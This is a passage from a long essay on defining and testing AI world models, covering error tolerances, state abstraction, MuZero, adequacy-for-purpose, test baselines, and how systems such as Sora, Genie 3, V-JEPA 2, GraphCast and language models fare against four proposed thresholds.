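The same note warns that total variation is hard to estimate. Even in the flat, where each drive has only two likely outcomes, measuring a success rate near 90% to within 0.01 would take about 3,500 drives through each doorway in each direction. Testing the 20-drive predictions directly is easier, because about 100 runs are enough to estimate the chance of one outcome, such as ending in the hall, to within 0.1. Staying within the one-step limit guarantees that a model meets the threshold, but a model that exceeds the limit may still meet the threshold, as the one that predicts 89%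 would if its error were slightly larger.

### What the model may leave out

The owners' chairs stand against the walls, and moving one changes the state of the real flat but not what the robot does. A model can therefore treat the two arrangements as one state. Researchers call this *state abstraction*, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* lists several standards for when it is safe. The strictest is *bisimulation*, which counts two states as the same if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states. The Myhill-Nerode tests used on the taxi networks apply a similar idea to worlds without chance.

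Bisimulation sometimes requires a model to include a detail that looks irrelevant. If a full dust bag makes a robot vacuum heavier, so that its wheels catch more often, the model has to record how full the bag is but can omit the bag's colour.

A model used for only one kind of question can leave out much more. Suppose all the doors are open, the dock is in the hall and the robot only ever needs to return to the dock. The kitchen and the bedroom are each one door from the dock, so a model could merge them and record only how many doors away the dock is, with "towards the dock" and "away from the dock" as its actions. Its latent state would be *control sufficient* for this task, meaning that an agent using it could do as well as one with access to the full history. But the owners could not use the model to find out which room the robot was in.

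In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues work out how the questions a model must answer determine what it must contain. Their test takes a policy and a function that scores each state. For each state, the test adds the expected reward on the next step to the expected score of the state that follows. That score is usually discounted a little because it comes later. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if they give the same total for every state, whichever policy and function are chosen from those sets.

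In the simplified flat with unlimited power and open doors, the state is just the robot's room. There are eight combinations of room and direction, and each needs three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to 1), which makes 24 numbers. If the dock is in the hall, the hall scores 1 and the other rooms score 0. A model that gives the right totals for both directions from every room must then have the right chance of ending in the hall in all eight cases, but the other 16 numbers can be wrong. If the model must also give the right totals with the dock in the kitchen, only eight numbers can be wrong, and adding a third position for the dock leaves none. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer models qualify as the policies and scoring functions become more varied, until only a perfect one is left. So requiring a model to answer every possible question also requires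 it to be complete.

They also prove that the best general-purpose predictor can be the wrong choice for a particular job. When a model is too small to represent everything, training it to match observed transitions as closely as possible may give wrong totals, even though another model of the same size would give exact ones.

MuZero is the classic example of a model built to predict only a few quantities. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three parts in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes that hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third predicts from each hidden state how well the game will go and which moves are promising. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare sequences of moves.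 MuZero is trained to predict rewards, how well the game will go and promising moves accurately over five steps. Nothing in the training forces the hidden state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and to set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, MuZero's search also did as well as a search with the real rules when both had up to ten seconds per move, although MuZero had trained with only about a tenth of a second per move.

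MuZero succeeds even though its model can't accurately evaluate every strategy. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two small control problems and the Atari game Breakout. The further a policy departed from the ones that had gathered the training data, the less accurately the model predicted its rewards. The search partly avoided this weakness by favouring moves that MuZero's policy rated as promising, for which the model was more accurate. A claim about what MuZero's model can do should therefore cover only questions about moves that the program is likely to consider.

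### Adequate for which job?

*Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), by the philosopher of science Wendy Parker, argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, instead of how accurately and completely it represents its target. The answer depends on the target and on who uses the model, how they use it and in what circumstances.

On her account, a tolerance such as the robot's 0.2 should depend on how much a planner could lose by relying on the model. Suppose one route home has a true success rate of 81% and another has 41%. A model that may be off by 0.2 could rate both at 61%, and the planner might pick the worse one. In general, as Lobel and Parr explain, the loss from planning with a faulty model is at most twice the error in its estimates. The owners of a robot vacuum cleaner might accept a possible loss of 40 percentage points,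 since at worst somebody has to carry it to its dock. If the same robot fetched an inhaler, they might accept no more than two points. The tolerance would then be 0.01, and a one-step error of 0.0005 or less would guarantee it over 20 drives.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* applies similar reasoning to the oversight of AI. It updates a framework called the AI Life Cycle Core Principles in response to a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The update ties the duty to validate a model to how the model is used, rather than to its type, such as renderer, simulator or planner. Validation becomes necessary when a system's inferences move physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification that other people rely on. The article explains that checking has to come first because developers may reuse a learned environment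 many times, and a mistake in it can then reach every system they train or certify there.

Some of the questions the article sets for deployers match the five limits, such as what the environment must represent and where it stops being reliable. Others go beyond those limits, such as what happens when the system reaches the edge of the model's competence and who can stop the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. Even a model that is perfectly accurate within its domain can be dangerous if nobody notices when the robot leaves that domain.

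A model that counts as a world model in a vacuum cleaner also counts as one in a medical robot, because its predictions are the same in both, as with the film studio's and the hospital's copies of one model. The job determines which threshold the model needs to meet. Some of what Parker counts towards adequacy also doesn't affect whether something is a world model. For example, a model that took a day to predict one drive would be inadequate for running a vacuum cleaner, but it could still be an accurate world model of the flat.

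### Passing for the wrong reason

A tolerance means little if a program that tracks nothing can meet it. Suppose each door is open half the time. A program that always predicts that the robot will stay in its present room is right about every drive at a shut door and about the one in ten drives at an open door where the robot fails to get through, or 55% overall. A program that tracks which doors are open and predicts the likelier result is right 95% of the time, which is the best possible score. A model that scores 75% is only halfway between the two.

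Real experiments need the same comparison. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes tests on small language models that read instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. Linear probes recovered the exact contents of about 75% of the beakers from the models' internal activity. A baseline that assumed no beaker ever changed got 63%, so the probes closed only about a third of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. They did better on text adventure games, with 95–97%. All the scores were lower when Andreas counted only cases in which the whole situation was right. The same would happen in the flat, where a robot that is right about each door 95% of the time, with independent errors, would be right about all four only 81% of the time.

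The vacuum's own threshold has a weakness of this kind. Suppose all the doors are open and the robot drives 20 times round the ring in one direction. Its wheels catch so often that it could end up almost anywhere. A program that gives each room a 25% chance is off by only 0.10 and passes easily. The same program would fail after a single drive, when the robot is 90% likely to be in the next room, which is why the table applies the tolerance at every step. The program would also fail if the door between the kitchen and the hall were shut and the robot kept driving round the ring from the hall by way of the bedroom. The robot would almost certainly finish in the kitchen, so the 25% guess would be off by 0.75.

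A lookup table is a harder baseline to beat. It stores every recorded run and, for a new question, returns the result of the most similar run. To distinguish a model from a lookup table, testers can train the model on 12 of the 16 door arrangements and test it on the other four. The training runs should include each door both open and shut, so that only the combinations are new. Testers should also fix the domain before they see any results. Otherwise a developer could drop the arrangements on which the model did badly and call the rest the domain.

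If someone claims that a network contains an internal record of the doors, the testers should also run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, as researchers did with Othello-GPT.

Animal psychologists have had a similar dispute. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Edward Tolman described rats that learned to reach food by crossing a round table and following an alley with several turns. The experimenters then blocked the alley and added 18 paths leading out from the table in different directions. The path chosen most often, by about a third of the rats, led almost straight to where the food had been. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned something like a map of the area, not just a series of turns.

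Nearly fifty years later, Andrew Bennett reviewed the evidence from insects, birds, rodents and other animals in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?* (1996). He argued that nobody had conclusively shown that any animal had such a map, because every novel shortcut had a simpler explanation. The animal might have taken the route before, kept a running total of its turns and distances (path integration), or recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and headed for it. Tolman's rats, for instance, may have headed for a lamp near the food. Bennett also recommended dropping the term "cognitive map" because researchers had given it so many conflicting definitions.

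That recommendation seems too strong. There is evidence besides behaviour, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point to place cells and grid cells, neurons in rats' brains whose activity corresponds to the animal's location. But Bennett's demand that experimenters rule out simpler explanations applies equally to machines. If a robot takes an unfamiliar way home through the bedroom, it may have a model of the flat, or it may be following an infrared beacon on the dock. A tester can switch off the beacon. She can also show the robot a distant door open and then shut, and check whether it avoids that route when it starts from a room where it can't see the door.

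The whole test of the robot's model could go as follows:

1. Before training, the tester writes down the five limits and reserves four door arrangements.
2. She puts the doors in one of the reserved arrangements and lets the robot tour the flat.
3. She chooses a sequence of drives that the robot has never made. The model predicts the probability of each room and charge level after one, five, ten and 20 drives.
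4. The robot carries out the sequence a few hundred times from the same starting point, and she compares the results with the predictions.
5. She repeats this for the other reserved arrangements, with tours that take different routes to the same state.
6. The model passes if its error stays within 0.2 in every case. If the no-change guess, the even guess or the lookup table passes too, the cases were too easy and she has to choose harder ones.

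### Thermostats and convenient worlds

An ordinary thermostat could not pass a test like this, because it only turns the heating on when the room is cold and makes no predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly excludes policies. It also excludes estimates of how good a situation is if they aren't based on a transition model, but it includes an internal transition model that a search uses repeatedly, like MuZero's.

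A more advanced thermostat might predict that ten minutes of heating will warm the room by half a degree, and that an open window will cancel the gain. If it passed a fair test, it would have a world model of the temperature in one room. We have already accepted models of chess and of a four-room flat, so we can accept this one too, even if the name sounds grand for so little. The full claim would not mislead anyone, because it would specify one variable and a horizon of an hour. Those who want the term to imply breadth can require a broad domain, as long as they don't confuse breadth with accuracy.

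A more worrying problem is that people can choose a domain to suit a model they already have. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that every language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time is a special case of a world model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. The argument is formally correct, but this transition model has no error at any horizon because it only appends the token it is given, which a typewriter can also do. Everything difficult about language lies in choosing the next token, which this definition counts as the action and not as part of the transition. A user therefore can't learn from the claim whether a language model can keep track of a locked door in a story.

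No definition can stop people from making true but trivial claims, but naming the domain makes the triviality easy to see. Letting the people who will rely on a model choose the domain remedies this. It also protects developers from critics who choose a domain after the fact, for example by rejecting a robot vacuum's model because it did not foresee a burst pipe.

Others would replace the single threshold with a scale. In the 2024 essay *Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building*, Andreas distinguishes maps, orreries and simulators. A map shows where things are. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, can also show where the planets will be, but not what would happen if one of them were heavier. A simulator can also show the effects of changes like that.

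These grades convey more than a yes or no, but people can still disagree about them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place their own definition, with Othello-GPT as a leading example, at the level of maps, but *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* compares a readable record of the Othello board to an orrery. The three grades also leave out accuracy, so a terrible simulator would outrank an excellent map. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* favors describing a system by a profile of its capabilities, and the five limits are a convenient way to write one. If no one-step prediction is off by more than 0.01, the vacuum's model will stay within a tolerance of 0.05 for five drives, 0.1 for ten and 0.2 for 20. Before the robot sets off for a room ten drives away, its owners still have to decide how large an error they can accept.

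## How the proposed thresholds classify disputed systems

Developers rarely state an error tolerance or a prediction horizon when they announce a world model. They usually describe its inputs and outputs, and some add test results. A description can show that a model has no action input, but not that its predictions are right. Descriptions and test results both matter for the four thresholds applied here: state representation, action-conditioned prediction, coherent multi-step simulation, and OpenWorldLib's combination of perception, interaction and memory.

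### Text-to-video generators

OpenAI has withdrawn Sora, the video generator that people have argued about most. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and the API was due to close on 24 September. The model may return, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relayed a report in October that a film-making start-up co-founded by a former head of Sora research was in talks to get access.

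Sora 2, the last version, turned a written description into a video with sound, which the user could not steer once it had started. A prompt could mention an action, but it could also state the result. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) credits the original Sora with simple forms of object permanence, meaning that things continue to exist while hidden, but this is the developer's description and not a measurement.

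Outsiders can't probe Sora's internal activity, but Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probed three smaller open models. These models generate a video by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The researchers ran this process backwards from existing videos, recorded the internal activity, and trained linear probes on it to tell physically possible events from impossible ones. Probes on the compressed video that the models work from scored 50%, which is chance, so the models had computed the distinction themselves. Probes on the best model, WAN-1.3B, averaged 81%, a little over 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

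Whether a video is possible or impossible is one bit of information, which is less than a record of the state because it doesn't include where the ball is. Esmati and colleagues report that probes can also recover some physical quantities. To look for causes, they added noise to one part of the network at a time and used the probes to measure how implausible the new video was. Noise can spoil a video in many ways, so the Othello experiments were more convincing, because researchers changed one square and checked that the moves changed to match.

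### Genie 3 and the Waymo World Model

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 accepts actions. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a system that generates a scene from a text prompt and draws it at 24 frames per second as a user moves through it. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather. An agent can perform only a limited range of actions directly, and interaction lasts a few minutes at most.

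Genie 3's developers put the model's visual memory at up to one minute. In their example, the trees beside a Greek temple look the same when they come back into view. If a user shut a kitchen door and returned 40 seconds later, it should still be shut, but the developers make no such promise after two minutes. Persistence also requires things to keep changing while out of view. If the user left a bath running, the water should be higher when they return.

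Parker-Holder and Fruchter give no error rates for Genie 3, and it isn't obvious what would count as an error, because the model invents its worlds and there is no real place to compare them with. Testers can check whether a world stays consistent and obeys ordinary physics, but not whether details such as the number of trees are correct.

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo built by adapting Genie 3 to driving, has a real counterpart. According to Waymo (2026), users can control it through driving inputs, the layout of the scene (including the behaviour of other road users) and language. It can also start from ordinary dashcam footage. It outputs camera images and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo describes an efficient variant for longer scenes but does not say how long anything persists out of view.

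Waymo advertises its model as a way to rerun a recorded drive and find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. This is a counterfactual question in the strict sense, and the answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted. If an engineer specifies that reaction through the layout controls, the engineer has supplied the most important part of the answer. Waymo shows sample videos but no measurements of accuracy. It could test the model by starting it at a recorded moment, giving it the steering and braking that followed, and comparing the simulated lidar with the recording, but this would cover only the actions the car actually took.

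Most systems of this kind are harder to test because testers cannot query their state. *From Generation to Simulation* examined 163 papers that present working models and found only six whose models let a user query objects or physical parameters while running. With the others, a tester has to look at the picture to tell whether a door is shut.

### Two models called V-JEPA 2

Some of the disagreement over Meta's V-JEPA 2 arises because two models share the name. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the base model on internet video. It takes a clip with parts hidden and predicts an internal description of those parts, without using actions as input. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version for robots, takes camera frames, seven numbers for the position, orientation and grip of a robot arm, and a proposed change to those numbers. It outputs a description of the next frame, which a separate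 search compares with a picture of the goal.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version, in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy that doesn't predict the outcomes of its actions, succeeded in 15% and 10%. They tested an action-conditioned version of NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos in one of the laboratories, and it never succeeded at either task. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

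These are good results for choosing the next action, but they come from ten trials per task in each laboratory and provide little evidence about longer simulations. The robot received pictures of the intermediate steps, and in the comparison with Cosmos the search covered only one action ahead. In one reaching test, the model got the direction right, but the movement it rated best was about half the correct length. A robot that observes the scene again after every movement can recover from that kind of error, but a 20-step rollout would carry it forward. The training clips were also only four seconds long.

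The base model's memory is worse than its reputation suggests. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that the original V-JEPA scored about 86% for object permanence on IntPhys, a benchmark of possible and impossible events. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 more directly, using pairs of scenes in which a ball goes out of view and then either continues or vanishes. The scenes in each pair differ only inside the hidden region. The model predicts what is in that region, and the test checks which scene the prediction is closer to.

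For a moving ball, the mid-sized model's prediction was at first closer to "still there" in 92% of scenes, but about 0.27 seconds later it was in none. The three sizes of the model kept a stationary ball in 13–41% of scenes on average, while copying the last view would have kept it in 97–98%. These figures depend on how much of the picture the test hides, and in one setting the mid-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

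The network still contained the information. A probe on V-JEPA 2's encoder, which describes the video, could identify what was in a box 3.5 seconds after it closed. But when applied to the output of the predictor, which fills in the gaps, the same probe found the ball in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed. This fault was easy to correct, at least for boxes. Another 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes raised the model's score on this test from 5% to 100%. They also raised its IntPhys score from 84% to 93%, but so did training without any boxes, so Xie and Alanwar conclude that the benchmark doesn't measure what the model retains.

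They did not test the robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, and their findings about the encoder may not apply to it. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so its predictor has to retain information about anything that has gone out of sight. They also did not test V-JEPA 2.1, a later model that, according to *MORE* (2026), represents fine spatial and temporal detail better. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales up the action-conditioned predictor and trains it on several kinds of robot, but still plans by comparing predictions with a goal image.

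### Robot policies and weather emulators

Octo is a vision-language-action model, a type of system World Labs classes as a planner. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. In Assran and colleagues' tests, it received a goal image and two previous frames, and produced the next four movements. An object that left the picture before those frames could not affect its output, and users could not query it about the effects of a different movement.

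Newer robot policies make this distinction harder to apply. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a predictor of future video features and a generator of actions together. Such a system might predict the result of any action a tester supplies, or it might predict only the future that goes with the action it was already going to take, in which case it couldn't be used to compare two routes.

*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) presents GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather emulator. GraphCast takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts it six hours ahead. Repeating this 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its input covers the whole globe, so nothing goes out of view, although the input leaves out whatever the grid is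 too coarse to show.

GraphCast has no action input, but a user can change the starting weather. Hakim and Masanam (2024) did this with Pangu-Weather, a similar model from Huawei, in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. The model produced a hurricane when they added a strong enough patch of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic, but not when they also removed all the moisture. But Selz and Craig (2023) found that very small changes to the starting weather grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather.

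### What do language models know?

A general language model takes in text, and often images, and writes text. A user can describe an action in a sentence, and any earlier text the model can still read may affect its answer. People disagree about whether the answer draws on a model of the world.

*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2024) accepts that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they gain by using next-word generation as an instrument. People also have "worldly knowledge", which depends on structured internal models of real things and processes. Yildirim and Paul think a language model could recover some of this worldly knowledge, and that how much will depend on a trade-off between the resources a world model requires and its usefulness for the tasks. For instance, a network that had to answer only one question about the robot vacuum's flat could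 memorize the answer. If it had to answer thousands, keeping a record of the doors might take fewer resources than memorizing every answer.

In their reply, *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that this treats language models as agents, when they are models, and that it suggests a system could acquire causal understanding just by being able to predict.

The first objection bears on whether a system can "know" something, but not on whether the term "world model" applies to it. Craik's tide predictor models the tide without knowing anything. Someone could agree with Goddu, Noë and Thompson that only agents have knowledge and still ask whether a language model correctly works out which doors are open.

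Their second objection is stronger. As in the winter road example, a system that learns only which events go together may get the effects of actions wrong. But text also contains many reports of what people did and what happened next, and some language models, such as Meta's Code World Model, also learn from recorded actions and their results. So the objection is a good reason to test language models' predictions about actions rather than assume they are wrong.

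Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025, humans beat every reasoning model on AutumnBench, though the scoring favoured people. In 2026, three language models gave only correct answers after reading about 1,000 room swaps. Each swap changes the state of a small world, so these models predicted the result of a long sequence of actions. Most of the other models in that test did badly, so language models should not all be classified together.

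Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), relaying a report in *Fortune*, describes a November result from Nvidia in which an agent built on OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of simulated object-handling tasks. The best specialised robotics model succeeded at 51%. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that early in the year its researchers had expected models like Sora to be the best route to robots, but had since changed their minds. The result shows that an agent can handle simulated objects well without a dedicated robot model, but not whether it predicts the results of its movements, because a success rate only measures how often it completes the task.

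### The systems against four thresholds

In the table, "met" requires a published measurement in the domain named in the row. "Not met" means the system lacks a necessary input or output, or failed a test. Abilities that only the developer has described count as "untested".

| System and domain | State representation | Action-conditioned prediction | Coherent multi-step simulation | Perception, interaction and memory |
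|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2: short clips of everyday scenes | Untested | Not met | Untested | Not met |
| Genie 3: a few minutes in an invented world | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Waymo World Model: road traffic | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| V-JEPA 2: short clips with hidden objects | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| V-JEPA 2-AC: one robot arm at a table | Untested | Met, one step ahead | Untested | Not met |
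| Language models: small worlds described in text | Met | Met by some | Met by some | Not met |
| Octo: one robot arm at a table | Untested | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Weather emulators: global weather for ten days | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |

Genie 3 and the Waymo model are the two systems that most resemble the common idea of a world model. Their developers' descriptions suggest that they could do well in every column of the table, but nobody has published the measurements that would show whether they do.

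V-JEPA 2 meets the first threshold because a probe can read the contents of a closed box from its encoder. For hidden objects, it would fail the stricter version of that threshold, which requires the network to use the information. V-JEPA 2-AC's planning results are evidence that it predicts what an arm movement does, but no study has probed how it represents the scene, and four seconds is too short to count as long-term memory.

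Weather emulators show a different pattern of results across the columns. They get no credit for learning to represent the present weather, because they receive it as input. They fail the second threshold only if it is read strictly as requiring an action input. They pass the third because Chu and colleagues also count a changed starting condition as an intervention, and Pangu-Weather responded sensibly to several such changes.

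The row for language models combines results from different systems. Researchers found readable states in small or older models whose internal activity they could examine, while the 1,000 swaps tested newer models only by their answers. No single model has passed all three tests. The row ends in "not met" because of the domain rather than any mistake by the model, since a world described in text gives it nothing to perceive.

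### Disputes that go away, and disputes that don't

Several of these disagreements disappear once people name the domain and the questions. The answer to "Is V-JEPA 2 a world model?" differs between the model that fills in hidden parts of a video and the model that predicts where a robot arm will go. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) places V-JEPA 2 "at a boundary", which is reasonable for a name that covers both models, but each model can be classified without that label. *From Generation to Simulation* groups V-JEPA 2-AC with systems that output actions, although the model outputs predictions and a search chooses the actions. This disagreement also disappears once people specify whether they are classifying the model or the whole robot.

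Whether a weather emulator's missing action input matters also depends on what the emulator is used for. Forecasting Thursday's rain doesn't require one, but predicting the effects of cloud seeding does. Similarly, Sora's lack of an action input didn't matter to a film-maker who wanted a convincing shot of a street, but it meant an engineer couldn't use the model to find out what would happen after a left turn.

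Other disputes remain because nobody has established the relevant facts. We don't know whether Genie 3 keeps any record of a door that is out of view, or only redraws what it generated within the last minute. A tester could shut a door, walk away for 30, 50, 70 and 90 seconds, and see how often it is still shut when she returns. She could also leave the bath running while she is away. If the door stayed shut but the bath never filled, the model would be reproducing earlier images, not simulating the room.

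It is also unknown whether an agent like the one built on GPT-6 Astra can predict the effects of its movements. Before each movement, including ones it would not have chosen, testers could have it predict where every object will end up, and score those predictions separately from the task. If it did well at the task but predicted poorly, that would suggest it relies on quick correction after each step, as V-JEPA 2-AC partly does.

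These tests would not settle one dispute. If a network contains the right answer but its predictions don't reflect it, as happened with the ball in the box, some researchers will say that it has a world model and uses it badly, while others will say that it has only the information needed for one, even though both sides would agree on every measurement. For a robot that has to fetch the ball, only the predictor's output matters, because the planner uses that output.
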